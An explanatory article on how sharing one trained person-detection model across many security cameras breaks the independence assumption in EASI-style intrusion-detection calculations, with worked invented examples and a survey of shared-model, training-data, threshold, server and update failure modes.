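# Common-mode failure when many security cameras run one shared detection model

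## How analysts calculate the chance of detecting an intruder in time

Common-mode failure occurs when several components fail in the same way, usually from a common cause. A site runs this risk if it sends the pictures from many security cameras to one trained model and lets that model decide for all of them whether a person is in view. An intruder whom the model overlooks at the first camera may get past the second and third for the same reason. Security analysts have a standard method, dating from the 1970s, for estimating how likely a guarded site is to catch an intruder in time. It multiplies together the chances that successive sensors miss, which is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one sensor does not affect the chance that the next one misses.

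A physical protection system is the equipment, procedures and people that guard a site, such as a nuclear plant, against theft and sabotage. Sensors detect the intruder. An operator then assesses the alarm, usually on video, to find out whether a person or a deer set it off. Fences, walls and locked doors delay the intruder while this goes on, and guards respond. Under *Electronic Security Systems*, the design guide that the US Department of Defense issued in July 2025, the clock for delaying and defeating an intruder starts only when a sensor or a person detects the intrusion, so even a strong fence gives the guards no extra time if the intruder crosses it before reaching the first sensor.

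Evaluators try to estimate the chance of detecting an intruder in time by combining figures for single sensors into a figure for the whole site. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025, covers the evaluation of both single components and the whole system.

### Detection, delay and the last useful alarm

The basic figure is a sensor's detection probability, the chance that it raises an alarm when an intruder passes through its zone. The probability of a miss, when the sensor fails to raise that alarm, is one minus the detection probability. DoD requires a detection probability of at least 0.95 from an intrusion sensor and sets 0.99 as the goal. After the sensor raises an alarm, the signal must reach an operator, the operator must judge it correctly and word must reach the guards. *Assessment of Physical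 Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) lists a separate probability for each of these steps.

Sensors also raise alarms when there is no intruder. A nuisance alarm has an identifiable cause other than an intruder, such as rain or an animal. DoD uses "false alarm" only for an alarm whose cause nobody can determine. Its guide allows an outdoor perimeter sensor an average of three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a day. At that rate, twenty sensors could send one operator sixty nuisance alarms a day, and the operator has to check each one.

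An intruder's route determines which sensors could detect them. An adversary path is a sequence of actions that would bring an intruder to the target. A typical facility has hundreds of these paths, according to *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007), a chapter from an international training course that the US government's Sandia National Laboratories runs for people who protect nuclear sites. Path analysis means estimating how likely the site is to detect and stop an intruder who follows a given path. The analyst breaks the path into tasks, estimates how long each takes, and marks where the sensors are, then repeats this for other paths to look for the weakest.

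Analysts count only alarms that leave the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. If the guards need four minutes, the analyst works back from the end of the path to the last sensor at which the intruder still has more than four minutes of work left. That sensor marks the critical detection point. Sensors beyond it don't improve the chance of detecting the intruder in time, even if they work perfectly.

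The probability of interruption is the chance that guards, once alerted, arrive before the intruder finishes. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (John Matter, 2007), another chapter of the Sandia course, defines it for a given path as the cumulative probability of detection up to and including the critical detection point. The course multiplies this by the probability of neutralization, the chance that the guards then gain control of the intruders. The product is the system's effectiveness on that path, and the lowest value over all paths is used as the effectiveness for the whole site. Camera detections and misses affect only the probability of interruption.

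### What a learned detector does

A person or a program has to examine a camera's images to detect an intruder. A learned video detector is a trained model that does this. It gives each image a score, which is higher the more the image resembles the examples of people in its training data, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers don't write rules for what a person looks like. They run labelled pictures through the model and adjust its internal numbers until the scores agree with the labels. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also causes more false alarms from animals such as foxes. A shared detector is one model that makes this decision for several cameras.

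Sites want such detectors largely because of nuisance alarms. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, wrote that nuisance and false alarms often overwhelm the operators who have to check them. Their paper was a follow-up to *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning*, in which Stubbs, Birch and colleagues (2017) at Sandia wrote that nobody had yet used deep learning to detect and assess targets autonomously in a physical security system. The Sandia group took an already trained image-recognition network and retrained it on the targets that matter to a guarded site. This method, called transfer learning, cut training time and kept accuracy high.

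Cost was another motive. Russell (2021), in *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, also from Sandia, wrote that physical security was one of the larger operating costs of US nuclear power plants and that the plants were looking for cheaper methods. He responded with a system that combines radar with video analytics and uses machine learning to distinguish intruders from moving foliage and bad weather.

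The US Department of Defense does not rank video analytics as a primary means of intrusion detection. Its guide rates conventional sensors as generally better on detection probability, nuisance alarms and cost. Designers may specify video analytics as an intrusion sensor where unusual site conditions make every other technology doubtful. A perimeter that depends on cameras alone should therefore be an exception on American bases, though the guide does not bind civilian sites or other countries.

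### The EASI formula

The method behind the arithmetic is EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as an evaluation that an analyst could run on a hand-held programmable calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gave key-by-key programs for two models, the larger of which could hold a path with 25 tasks and 25 sensors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had paid for some of this work. In *Research Information Letter No. 23* (1979), Levine, the head of the commission's research office, recommended EASI as an aid in drafting regulations and carrying out evaluations, and named Argonne, Oak Ridge and Savannah River among its early users. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the second edition of the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, sets out the method again,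 and students in the Sandia course run it in a spreadsheet.

The analyst supplies four kinds of input:

- for each sensor i, its detection probability, P(Dᵢ);
- a single figure, P(C), for the chance that word of an alarm reaches the guards;
- for each task, the mean and standard deviation of the time the intruder needs;
- the mean and standard deviation of the guards' response time.

EASI first works out the probability that sensor i produces an alarm that the guards hear about:

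P(Aᵢ) = P(Dᵢ) × P(C)

Next comes the race between intruder and guards. Let μᵢ be the mean time the intruder still needs after sensor i, minus the mean response time. Let σᵢ² be the variance of that remaining time plus the variance of the response time. EASI assumes that both times follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they are independent of each other. Their difference then follows a normal distribution too, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The guards win the race when the difference is above zero. The probability of that, given an alarm at sensor i, is P(R|Aᵢ), and it equals the area under the bell curve to the right of zero. Pocket calculators had no convenient key for that area, so EASI uses an approximation:

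P(R|Aᵢ) ≈ exp(1.7 μᵢ/σᵢ) / (1 + exp(1.7 μᵢ/σᵢ))

The approximation is accurate. If the guards arrive on average just as the intruder finishes, μᵢ is zero and the formula gives 0.5, which is the exact value. With a margin of one standard deviation, it gives 0.846, and the exact value is 0.841.

The last step adds up the sensors, from the first on the path to the nth:

P(I) = P(R|A₁) P(A₁) + Σ(i = 2 … n) P(R|Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ) × Π(j = 1 … i−1) (1 − P(Aⱼ))

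P(I) is the probability of interruption. The i-th term in the sum is the probability that sensors 1 to i−1 all fail to alert the guards, sensor i alerts them, and they arrive in time. Only one sensor can be the first to alert the guards, so these events are mutually exclusive and the analyst can add their probabilities. The same expression for a first detection appears in U.S. Department of Energy slides on an IAEA research project that compared assessment methods from several countries.

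An invented example in Bennett and Sasser has three sensors with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.97 and 0.97, a communication probability of 0.9 and a mean response time of four minutes. When the first sensor raises an alarm, the intruder still needs 7.6 minutes to finish, so the guards almost certainly arrive in time. This sensor therefore adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the chance of detecting the intruder in time. At the second sensor the intruder needs only 3.6 more minutes. The guards then arrive in time about 13 times in 100, which adds 0.08. At the third sensor only six seconds remain, so it adds nothing. The total is 0.352, even though two of the sensors each detect 97 intruders in 100. Raising the first sensor's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the total to 0.751. Halving the response time instead increases it to 0.907.

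### Where the formula multiplies misses

The last factor, Π(1 − P(Aⱼ)), is the probability that every earlier sensor failed to alert the guards. Writing it as a product assumes that the sensors miss independently, meaning that knowing one sensor missed does not change the probability that another misses. The mathematical appendix to Bennett and Sasser explicitly assumes that the intruder's and the guards' times are independent of each other, and that the durations of the separate tasks are independent too. However, it uses the product without stating that the sensors are independent.

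EASI also treats communication failures as independent, and the mistake is easier to see here. P(C) is a factor in every P(Aⱼ), so the formula in effect gives each alarm a separate chance of getting through. Suppose two sensors never miss and the communication probability is 0.9. The formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, that at least one alarm reaches the guards. But if the 0.1 chance of failure represents a radio channel that is dead for the whole intrusion, both alarms fail together and the correct probability is 0.9. An analyst could fix this by taking P(C) out of the product and applying it once at the end. Sensor misses have no equally simple fix, because they seldom depend on each other so completely.

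A simpler variant shows the multiplication without the rest of the machinery. The Sandia course that Matter describes used VEASI, the "very simplified" EASI, which fixes the delay and response times and drops the communication probability. P(R|Aᵢ) is then 1 for every sensor up to the critical detection point and 0 for every sensor after it, and the long sum collapses to

P(I) = 1 − (1 − P(D₁)) × (1 − P(D₂)) × … × (1 − P(Dₖ))

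where k is the sensor at the critical detection point. Computing the chance that all sensors miss by multiplying their separate miss probabilities is the product rule. According to Matter, the course chose VEASI over the full EASI because it was closer to the codes that the US Department of Energy's own analysts used.

### The product rule in official teaching

*Path Analysis* (2011), an exercise from the Sandia course, gives students the rule for a series of sensors as "multiply the probabilities of nondetection; then subtract from 1.0". The model solution applies it to two sensors guarding the same barrier, with miss probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, to get a combined detection probability of 0.95. Neither the instruction nor the solution includes a condition about independence.

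DoD's *Electronic Security Systems* (2006), a design guide since cancelled, multiplies sensors' miss probabilities to meet a detection requirement. In its example, a critical asset needs a detection probability of 99%, but the site rules out the only sensor rated that high. The designer pairs a fibre-optic sensor on the fence with a buried cable, each rated at 95%, and counts an alarm from either as a detection. Each misses 5% of intrusions, and 5% of 5% is 0.25%, so the pair reaches 99.75%. The guide calls this an academic case study and says the figures were chosen for convenience. But the same chapter gives 95% as the highest detection probability a single system can realistically reach, which makes multiplication the ordinary way to get to 99%. A sensor that responds to strain in a fence and one that responds to disturbance at a buried cable should, however, be less likely to miss the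 same intrusion than two cameras running the same model.

The intrusion detection chapter of the July 2025 edition omits the example and any other calculation that multiplies miss probabilities. DoD keeps the conclusion that "each additional layer increases the overall probability of detection," but does not say by how much. This is nearly always true, since a second sensor only has to catch something the first one missed. The chapter no longer commits designers to a number that assumes independent misses, but it gives them no other way to calculate one.

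Newer software also keeps the assumption. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (2023), Ozkutuk and Chirayath criticized EASI for giving one number with no measure of uncertainty, and built a Monte Carlo version. Their program repeats the calculation many times, each time randomly drawing a new detection probability for every protection layer of a hypothetical facility. After 100,000 runs for each set of conditions, the mean probability of interruption was between 0.73 and 0.86, and the choice among normal, Poisson and uniform distributions for the draws made little difference.

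The paper describes no correlation between the draws for different layers. Because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, the average chance that every layer misses matches what the product rule gives for the mean values, however many runs the program makes. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about each layer's own figure, but does not account for the possibility that the layers fail on the same intrusion.

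Byrum and colleagues describe a broader shift in the field from adding up layers on a path to combat simulations that include detection. Some of these tools run hundreds of simulated attacks and count how many the guards defeat. A simulation that decides each sensor's success by a separate random draw still multiplies the sensors' chances of a miss, as the formula does, but the multiplication is harder to see in the code.

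### An invented path with five cameras

At a hypothetical site, an intruder follows one path through five camera zones, and each camera has a detection probability of 0.9. The guards need four minutes to respond. An intruder leaving the fourth zone needs five more minutes to finish, and one leaving the fifth needs two. The fourth camera is therefore the critical detection point, the last point where detection leaves the guards enough time. To focus on missed detections, the example assumes that the times are fixed and every alarm reaches the guards.

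| Camera zone | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Chance that every camera so far has missed | Is an alarm here in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.001 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | yes |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | no |

Each of the four useful cameras misses one intruder in ten, so by the product rule the chance that all four miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The probability of timely detection is therefore 0.9999, which under these assumptions is also the probability of interruption. The fifth camera improves the record of what happened but does not change these probabilities.

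Bennett, Sasser and Levine all warned that a method this simple makes the user responsible for supplying data that match the real system. This is difficult for the five cameras because testing them one at a time can establish each camera's 0.9 chance of detection, but not the 0.0001 chance that four of them all miss an intruder. That figure comes only from multiplying the individual chances of a miss. Four cameras that always missed the same intrusions would pass the same tests and let one intruder in ten through.

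## What independence means and why changing conditions break it

Independence has an exact mathematical definition. Write M₁ for the event that the first camera misses an intrusion and M₂ for the event that the second one does. The two misses are independent if

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂)

This is the same as P(M₂ | M₁) = P(M₂). With three or more cameras, the multiplication must hold for every group, not just every pair. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied software that screens network traffic in successive stages and proved that, with three or more stages, how often each pair fails together does not determine the overall risk.

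Engineers also use "independent" loosely, for parts that have separate cables, power or designers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complained about this in *Modelling software design diversity* and pointed out that only the statistical meaning has a formal definition. Cameras on separate poles with separate power supplies can still miss the same person.

A weaker property, conditional independence, is easier to believe in. Two misses are conditionally independent if the multiplication works once the conditions x of the intrusion are known:

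P(M₁ and M₂ | x) = P(M₁ | x) × P(M₂ | x)

Conditional independence can hold for every x while ordinary independence fails. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives an example with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 given by the product rule. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes tails on the other more likely too.

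### Common cause, common mode and knock-on failures

Engineers have several names for failures that happen together, and they don't agree on how to use them. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal Nuclear Safety, reported that one of these names, common-cause failure, had no standard definition and meant "different things to different people".

The usual distinction is between why things fail and how they fail. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause. If a lightning strike disables one camera and leaves another sending a frozen picture, those are common-cause failures, even though the cameras failed in different ways.

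In a common-mode failure, several components fail in the same way. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), a definition taken from the IAEA, also requires a single event or cause. IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, which quotes a 2013 ISO technical report, allows different causes. Under the ISO wording, two cameras that both send pictures too dark to use have a common-mode failure even if one has a dirty lens and the other a dead lamp. When a shared detector scores the same person below the alarm threshold at three cameras, the failure is common-mode under both definitions and also common-cause.

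One failure can also trigger another. For example, a faulty camera might flood the network with data and block the next camera's video. An American Petroleum Institute standard, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, excludes such cases because common-cause failures must not be consequences of one another. An engineer can stop a knock-on failure by isolating the cameras from each other, but isolation doesn't prevent misses by a shared detector, because a miss at the first camera doesn't cause a miss at the second. The first miss is only evidence that the intrusion is hard to detect.

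### Eckhardt and Lee's argument

Eckhardt and Lee worked on software for jobs such as flight control, where an error can kill people. One proposed safeguard was to have separate teams each write a version of the same program, then use the output that most versions agree on. Supporters hoped that versions written separately would fail independently.

Competent teams could write many different programs to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function. If we draw two of these programs independently at random, with no contact between their teams, each fails on a given input x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)².

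In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(one program fails) = E θ

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

E stands for the average, and Var θ is the variance, the average squared distance of θ from its mean. (E θ)² is the product rule's answer, so the variance is the amount by which the product rule underestimates the probability of joint failure. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee concluded that people who multiply failure probabilities assume, usually without saying so, that all inputs are equally hard.

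Littlewood and colleagues worked through an example with five possible inputs. One input, which occurs 99% of the time, never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly drawn program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, such a program fails 0.58% of the time. The product rule gives about 0.003% for two programs failing together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, 110 times higher. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 0.58% to 64%.

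Even good programs have this problem, because it depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee described a hypothetical case where about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the average failure probability is only 0.0002. By the product rule, five versions deciding by majority vote would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but accounting for the uneven difficulty raised the number of versions needed to seventeen.

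### From programs to cameras

For a guarded site, let x be the conditions of one intrusion: the light, the weather, and the intruder's posture and clothing. Let θ(x) be the probability that a camera running the shared detector misses under those conditions. If the misses are conditionally independent given x, all n cameras miss with probability θ(x)ⁿ, and over all intrusions the probability of a joint miss is

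E[θⁿ] ≥ (E θ)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the product rule. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve tⁿ bends upwards and so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average.

Eckhardt and Lee got their randomness by drawing different programs, but a site with a shared detector has drawn only one. As Littlewood and colleagues noted, identical copies of a program that receive the same input all fail together. If the cameras sent the detector identical pictures, every miss would be a joint miss. Cameras can miss separately because their pictures differ in distance, angle, background and image noise. For a shared detector, θ(x) is therefore the fraction of possible views under conditions x in which the model misses.

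Conditional independence is also harder to justify for cameras, because it depends on how completely x describes the intrusion, whereas for Eckhardt and Lee it followed from the random draw. If x records the weather but not the intruder's coat, and the coat matters to the detector, the misses remain linked even after the weather is known, because the coat stays the same all along the path. E[θⁿ] is then too low, though still no lower than the product rule's figure.

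Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether difficulty could account for all the dependence between image classifiers. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, each on separate data. The two networks' errors had a correlation of about 0.58, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.28, but statistical tests still rejected independence. In the groups where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. The networks' own uncertainty is a rough measure of x, and a better one might have removed more of the dependence. Still, an analyst who sorts intrusions into "day" and "night" should not expect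 the misses within each group to be independent.

### The invented path with a blind spot

The hypothetical site of the previous section has four cameras that can raise an alarm in time, each missing 10% of intrusions. Suppose that in 5% of intrusions the conditions are such that the shared detector misses every time, and that in the other 95% it misses 5.26% of the time, independently at each camera. Each camera still misses 10%, because 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. The chance of a joint miss is very different:

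P(all four miss) = 0.05 × 1⁴ + 0.95 × 0.0526⁴ = 0.050007

| Cameras | All miss, by the product rule | All miss, with the blind spot | If all have missed, chance that one more would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0526 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0501 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0500 | 0.9999 |

The four cameras miss together in about 5% of intrusions, which is 500 times the product rule's figure, so the probability of interruption falls from 0.9999 to 0.95. The second camera nearly halves the chance that the intruder gets through, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. A hundred more would not bring that chance below 0.05, because they would all miss in the same 5% of intrusions. After two misses, the intrusion is very probably one of the blind-spot cases, in which the next camera always misses (last column of the table).

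Even a partial blind spot can make the product rule's estimate far too low. If the detector misses 80% of the time in the worst 5% of intrusions, and the overall miss rate stays at 10%, all four cameras miss with probability 0.02. If it misses half the time in those intrusions, the probability is 0.003, still about 30 times the product rule's estimate of 0.0001. With a partial blind spot the risk has no fixed floor, so adding cameras helps, but in the 80% case each new one removes only about a fifth of the remaining risk. If the variation is mild, with a miss rate of 15% in half of all intrusions and 5% in the rest, the product rule is too low by a factor of only 2.6. The error therefore depends mostly on the few worst conditions. For the product rule to be right to within a factor of two in this example, a total blind spot could cover no more than about one intrusion in 10,000.

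*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) used the same structure to test how the independence assumption affects a program that works out the state of a scene from a vision-language model's output. A hidden "nuisance event" changed the error rates of several features at once. The program received the exact error rate of each feature, so only the independence assumption was wrong. It compensated by keeping up to 4.6 times as many possible states under consideration as it would have needed with the true joint probabilities. The product rule can't compensate this way because it gives a single number, which contains all of the error.

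### The case against the product rule, premise by premise

The argument that the product rule overstates a site's protection has five premises:

1. Multiplying miss probabilities gives the chance of a joint miss only if the misses are independent.
2. A shared detector's chance of a miss varies with the conditions of the intrusion.
3. The cameras on a path meet much the same conditions during one intrusion.
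4. Differences between the cameras' views do not cancel the effect of the shared conditions.
5. The analyst enters average miss probabilities.

If all five premises hold, the true chance of a joint miss is higher than the product of the individual miss rates. Premise 1 is the definition of independence, except that dependent misses can occasionally have a joint chance equal to that product.

Few dispute that detection varies with conditions. According to the trade publication IFSEC Global, a sensor's probability of detection depends on the target's size, speed and orientation, the sensitivity setting, the weather, the site and the maintenance. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2014), proposed including variability in EASI's probability of interruption. Doing so corrects the product rule only if the variation is shared, so that one bad night lowers every camera's detection probability at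 once.

The effect of this variation has to be measured, and it may be small. Li measured the correlation between errors at two stages of network intrusion detection for six language models. The average correlation was 0.30, but on one dataset it was about zero. Li also compared stages run by the same model with stages run by different models, and attributed the dependence to samples that were hard for both stages rather than to the shared model. Network traffic is very different from video, but the result suggests that hard conditions can produce joint failures whether or not the parts of a system share a model.

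#### Conditions can change along the path

An intruder may walk from a dark corner into floodlight, and a shower may pass. If the conditions at each camera had nothing to do with those at the next, the product rule would be correct even for a shared detector. For two cameras the general formula is

P(both miss) = E θ₁ × E θ₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of a miss under the conditions each camera meets. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two tend to be high in the same intrusions, zero when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Littlewood and Miller derived a formula of this form for programs written by different methods.

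The objection therefore holds to the extent that conditions change. Suppose that, on the invented path, a blind spot at one camera has an 80% chance of persisting at the next, while the share of intrusions affected at each camera stays at 5%. All four cameras then miss with probability 0.026, or 0.007 if the chance of persisting is 50%. Both figures are below 0.05, which is no longer a floor, but they are still about 260 and 70 times the product rule's answer. Clothing, build and most weather last longer than the few minutes an intruder needs to pass four cameras, so blind spots seem likely to persist often.

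#### Cameras see different views

A detector that misses a person from the front may detect them from the side. Older work on software gives this some support. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made programs fail and reran the programs on slightly different inputs. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0 and 99% of the time. A change of view can thus remove a failure completely or barely affect it, and an analyst cannot tell which without testing.

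Gottschalk and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the camera problem, using three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and showing each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. The average correlation between errors was about 0.25, well below the 0.57 to 0.74 they measured for pairs of networks looking at the same pictures, so different views clearly help. But the errors were still far from independent. The separately trained networks were right between 70% and 82% of the time, and multiplying their error rates predicts that all five would be wrong on about one digit in 1,100. All five were wrong on about 3 in 100, roughly thirty times as many. These were toy images and weak classifiers, so the factor does not carry over to a guarded site. Each angle also had its own network, an advantage that cameras sharing one detector would not have.

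Different camera views can even make the covariance negative. A low sun might dazzle an east-facing camera in the morning and a west-facing one in the evening, but never both at once, so the product rule would overestimate how often that pair fails together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that errors from different kinds of sensors are approximately independent, on the grounds that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". If so, developers aiming for an error probability of one in a billion could test each system on around 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

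Independence may be a reasonable assumption for some pairs of sensors, but somebody has to check it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation between two systems to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. The assumption is much less plausible for cameras that share a detector than for a camera paired with a radar.

#### Analysts can enter worst-case figures

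An analyst who follows Bennett and Sasser's advice to match the data to the real site could use the figure for the worst night of the year instead of an average.

If misses are independent once the conditions are known, the product rule gives an upper bound when it uses the worst-case miss probability. Let θ_max be the highest miss probability under any conditions that can occur. The chance that all n cameras miss is then at most θ_maxⁿ. Suppose the detector misses 20% of intruders in bad conditions, which apply to a tenth of intrusions, and 8.9% otherwise, for an average of 10%. The probability that four cameras all miss is about 0.0002. The product rule gives 0.0001 with the average miss probability, which is too low, and 0.0016 with the worst-case probability, which is a safe overestimate.

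*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) gives a tighter limit for two programs. The chance that both fail is at most θ_max times the chance that one fails. Extending the same reasoning to the four cameras gives 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008, half the previous bound. The paper also covers the case where θ_max is unknown. The only safe value is then 1, so the limit is just the chance that one program fails.

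At a real site, the worst miss probability anyone has measured may be well below θ_max. If testers run thirty trials under conditions drawn at random from those in which intrusions occur, a blind spot that covers 5% of intrusions has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of never coming up. If they run all thirty on one dry afternoon, they may have no chance of finding it. If they miss the blind spot, their worst-case figure will come from the other 95% of conditions. In the invented example, that figure is 0.0526, which is lower than the true average, and the product rule turns it into a joint-miss probability of about 0.000008.

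A worst-case entry can also fail in conditions that testers did include. If a detector misses 20% of people in fog, and every camera misses the same people, then four cameras in fog will all miss a person 20% of the time, not the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent. The worst-case defence works only if the list includes the right condition and defines it narrowly enough that the remaining misses are independent. Testing can get a site partway there for weather and lighting, but not for a peculiarity of the trained model that nobody has thought to look for.

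### When an alarm needs two sensors to agree

So far one detection has been enough to raise an alarm. A site might instead require two sensors to agree, in order to cut nuisance alarms, and dependence then has the opposite effect. The system now misses if either sensor misses:

P(M₁ or M₂) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) − P(M₁ and M₂)

Each camera's own miss probability is fixed, so anything that raises the chance that both miss lowers the chance that at least one does. If two cameras each miss 10% of intrusions independently, a system that needs both to detect an intrusion misses 19%. With the shared blind spot, the system misses 14.7%, and if the cameras always missed the same intrusions, it would miss 10%. Li proved a general version of this and called it dependence duality.

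The reversal applies when every sensor has to agree. If an alarm needs any two of the four cameras on the invented path, the system misses an intrusion whenever three or more cameras miss it. That happens in 0.37% of intrusions if misses are independent and in 5.05% with the blind spot, so dependence is harmful again.

Requiring two cameras to agree also prevents fewer false alarms when they share a detector. Suppose each camera raises a false alarm for one fox in ten. If these errors are independent, both cameras raise a false alarm for one fox in a hundred. If 5% of foxes always trigger the detector, errors on the rest are independent, and each camera's overall rate is still one in ten, both raise a false alarm for about one fox in nineteen.

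## How a shared model, training set or software update makes cameras miss together

Fog can make four cameras miss the same person even if they have nothing else in common. Cameras that share software can also miss the same person on a clear day. They may run the same model or different models with a common origin, and they may depend on the same settings, server and updates.

| What the cameras share | How it leads to joint misses | Permanent or sudden? | Would operators notice? |
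|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every camera has the same blind spots | Permanent until someone retrains or replaces the model | No, unless a test happens to include the right conditions |
| Training set | Separately trained models have the same gaps | Permanent | No, and test pictures from the same source may have the same gaps |
| Pretrained base | Products with different names inherit the same weaknesses | Permanent | No, and the buyer may not know about the common base |
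| Alarm threshold or masking rule | One setting discards the same weak detections everywhere | Sudden after a change of setting, gradual if the scenes change | Rarely, since the main visible effect may be fewer nuisance alarms |
| Server | It stops, delays or repeats the pictures from every camera | Sudden | Yes if the pictures stop, less surely if they freeze |
| Software update | It changes any of the above at every camera at once | Sudden | Yes if the cameras stop, no if they only detect less |

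### From training data to a joint miss

A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed afterwards, so the model gives the same picture the same score whichever camera it comes from. An intruder whose coat gets a low score at one camera will tend to get a low score at the next, unless the view differs enough to raise it. Neither a missed person nor an empty yard triggers an alarm, so the operators have no reason to look. An intruder who knew of a weakness in the shared model could rely on it at every camera.

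Cameras that each run a separately trained model can still miss the same things if all the models learned from the same pictures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several models trained on one dataset all fail on the same case. Its motivating example is a person who applies to several banks or employers and gets the same wrong answer from each. Training another model on the same data can help with errors that come from chance in a training run, such as the random starting weights, but it does little when the dataset itself has a gap.

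Their example of a gap is a group so rare that the dataset contains no member of it. If the group makes up a share p of the population and the dataset has n examples, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in 1,000 and a dataset of 1,000 examples, that is 37%. If the group is missing, every model trained on the dataset has no evidence about it, even if each is very accurate overall. Training more models on the same data doesn't help, but a dataset of 5,000 examples lowers the chance to 0.7%.

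Errors in the labels can have the same effect if they follow a pattern. An annotator who overlooks a person now and then mostly adds noise. But if annotators follow instructions to skip people who are largely hidden behind an object, every model trained on those labels will tend to treat such people as background. The developer's tests may not reveal this, because if the test labels follow the same instructions, the tests count the missed detection as correct.

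### Pretrained bases, settings and servers

A vendor can use transfer learning, as the Sandia group did, to turn someone else's general image model into a person detector. Two vendors who start from the same base model may train on different data and sell under different names, but the base still determines what information about the picture reaches the layers each vendor trained. If the base model's output barely changes when a dim figure enters the scene, both products will struggle to find that figure. A site that buys from both vendors to get two different detectors may find them less different than it expected.

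A shared alarm threshold can make cameras miss together even if the model works well. A threshold that suits the bright scenes in the developer's tests may be too high for a darker site, where people get lower scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem in a trial of Google's system at 12 sites, where the new images differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration. Screening services can check a threshold against real cases because they find several cancers for every thousand women they examine, but a guarded site may go years without an intruder to check against.

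Masking rules suppress nuisance alarms by making the system ignore part of the picture or certain kinds of object. Copying one rule to every camera can make them all discard the same real detections. Operators will see fewer alarms after the change and will probably welcome the drop.

If one server runs the detector for all the cameras, a crash stops detection everywhere. Blank screens make a crash obvious, but a server that falls behind or keeps sending the detector an old frame is harder to spot. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the faults that corrupt sensor data before a vehicle combines it, so extra sensors may not compensate for them. It also describes calibration faults, which shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

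### Updates that stop every camera and updates that don't

A well-documented example of one update causing many simultaneous failures comes from computer security. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small configuration file that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

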